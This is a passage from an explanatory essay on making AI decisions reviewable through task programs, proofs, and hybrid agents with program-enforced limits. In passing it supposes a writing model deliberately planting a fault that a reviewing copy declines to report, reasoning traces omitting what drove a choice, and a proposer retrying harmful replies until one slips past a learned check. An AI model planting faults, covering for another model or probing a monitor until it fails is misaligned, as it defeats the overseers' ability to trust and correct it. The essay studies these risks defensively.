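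Developers currently rely mostly on testing and on *red-teaming*, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods can find faults but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Developers can also read the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. This reasoning can reveal a plan, but it might omit something that influenced the model's choice. With a task program, people can review the code that determines the decision.

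Even if only the program is deployed, the model that writes it could be unsafe while writing. A coding agent runs tests, edits files and may have access to other systems, so developers still need to contain and monitor it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing proofs with an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns only mathematics and computer science. A model that writes refund programs is harder to isolate because it has to know something about shops and customers.

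### When there is too much code to read

A reviewer can read three conditions in a refund program in a minute, but a capable model could produce far more code than that. If it wrote half a million lines in ten working days, one reviewer reading 1,200 lines a day would need about 20 months to read them, and keeping up would take 42 reviewers. Small programs also add up, and 500 new ones a day at 60 lines each would occupy 25 reviewers.

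Under that pressure, a company may hire more reviewers, slow down the model or skim the code. Skimming takes the least effort, but it loses most of the benefit of readable code. In the Flappy Bird controller, three tests that did nothing were enough to mislead a quick reader about how the program worked.

A second language model could help review the programs. Suppose that 1 program in 100 has a serious fault and that human reviewers catch 90% of these, so that 1 program in 1,000 gets through with a fault. If the model also catches 90%, and its errors are independent of the human reviewers' errors, this falls to 1 in 10,000. But independence is a strong assumption. If the reviewing model is a copy of the writing model, it may overlook the same faults that the writing model missed, and if the writing model planted a fault deliberately, the copy might not report it even if it detected it.

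Proofs are a better way to reduce how much people have to read, because a proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of Python. People could read those 300 lines and the specification, and leave the rest to the checker. A false proof wouldn't pass even if the program's author were careless or hostile.

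Dividing the program into parts can make the proofs far easier to find. In a simple model with two choices at each step, a blind search for a 40-step proof has to consider $2^{40}$ possibilities, or about a trillion. Splitting it into two 20-step proofs reduces the total to about two million. Real proofs don't always divide so neatly. Separate parts also help reviewers.

Translating old software into a new programming language is a good candidate for this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a language model that translates C into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. The old program supplies most of the specification, since the new one has to behave the same way. If a checker can confirm that it does, nobody has to read every translated line. Dalrymple and colleagues also require proof that certain security flaws are absent, because a faithful translation would otherwise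 reproduce the old program's mistakes. Proving that two differently organised programs are equivalent remains hard in general.

A new refund system has no old program to match, so people have to write the specification. The faulty program above would satisfy the rule "never pay more than the price" if the rule applied to each payment separately, but not if it applied to the total paid for an order. Proofs let reviewers spend less time reading code, but they have to be much more careful about what they ask the checker to prove.

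### Which tasks allow a fixed program

A fixed program works only for tasks whose important inputs someone can list in advance and whose rules don't change too quickly. Refund forms, payroll, access permissions and many kinds of machine control fit this description fairly well. Investigating a new scientific question does not fit, because finding out which facts matter is part of the work.

The task also has to recur. If an hour of review costs $100 and the program then makes 100,000 decisions, review costs a tenth of a cent per decision, compared with $100 if the program makes only one. Reviewing a program that runs once is barely different from supervising an agent directly. When a coding agent writes a script, runs it and throws it away, reading the script first amounts to approving the agent's next action.

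A good program can stop working well when the world changes. When gravity was reversed in the Flappy Bird tests from *Code to Control*, for example, refitting the constants wasn't enough, and the language model would have had to write a different program. The shop would face the same problem if a new law let customers get refunds without returning the goods. It would need some way to notice that the program was out of date, then pay to have it rewritten and reviewed.

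A program can pass on unfamiliar cases, as the refund program does. Suppose the refund program decides 95% of 10,000 claims a day and sends the other 500 to people or to a language model. If they go to a language model, an agent that nobody can read still decides the unusual cases, where judgement matters most. Task programs could therefore take over a large share of the decisions in a job while removing a much smaller share of the risk.

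Rudin suggests a rule under which nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. This would push organisations to find out how well simple models can perform. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer has to prove that no such interpretable model exists. For agents, this proof would usually be infeasible because it would require finding the return of the best possible program, which researchers have done only on very small problems.

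Rudin's weaker alternative is more practical. Organisations that deploy a black box would have to report how well interpretable methods did on the same task. An agent's developer could publish the return of the best task program they found, the language it was written in, and how long they searched. Others could then try to find a better program.

### Letting a network perceive and a program decide

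In a hybrid agent, a network takes the messy inputs that a program can't handle, most clearly in perception. Weng's VizDoom program, which looks for a medical kit in the screen image, averaged 0.94 over ten games, but its worst score was 0.29. An earlier program that received object information directly averaged about 1.01. For robots, Weng suggests using small networks for perception and code for rules, safety limits and recovery from mistakes, with a language model revising the code after failures. He hasn't tested this division of work.

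The strongest argument for hybrids is that a system can have a clear safety rule even if some of its parts don't. Engineers can specify how far a car must stay from a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly how a pedestrian looks in a camera image. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with such rules and a simpler backup system. Monitors check whether the assumptions behind the rules still hold, and switch to the backup when they don't. For example, a monitor that measured braking could detect that a wet road had made REVEL's assumption about stopping distances unsafe.

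The program still depends on the network's output. If the network misreads one email in 1,000, a shop with 10,000 emails a day makes ten wrong decisions a day, even with a perfect program. Adding a second network with independent errors would reduce this to about one every hundred days. But a dishonest customer may deliberately write an email that both networks misread. The program is much safer if it gets the important facts from other sources. For instance, it should use the warehouse's records, which a customer can't change by email, to check whether the item was returned.

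When the network proposes actions instead, the program has to recognise the bad ones. To apply a rule such as "if the reply is harmful, don't send it", the program would need another network to decide what counts as harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues include specifications of this kind in their framework, as logical rules that use learned concepts. Someone who reads the rule learns where the safety check happens but very little about which replies would pass it.

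A capable proposer can also put a lot of pressure on such a check. Suppose the check wrongly passes 1 harmful reply in 1,000. If the proposer makes one harmful suggestion, the check is quite reliable. If it tries 1,000 different ones and keeps going until something passes, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

assuming that the attempts are independent. A proposer that learns from each rejection would probably need fewer.

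The program gives much firmer protection when it enforces a limit that it can calculate by itself. For example, it could add up the refunds and refuse any that would take the day's total above $5,000. If every payment has to go through the program, refunds can't exceed that amount even if the network misreads the emails or a customer writes one that tricks it. The program couldn't use a similar total to stop the network from sending a customer bad advice.
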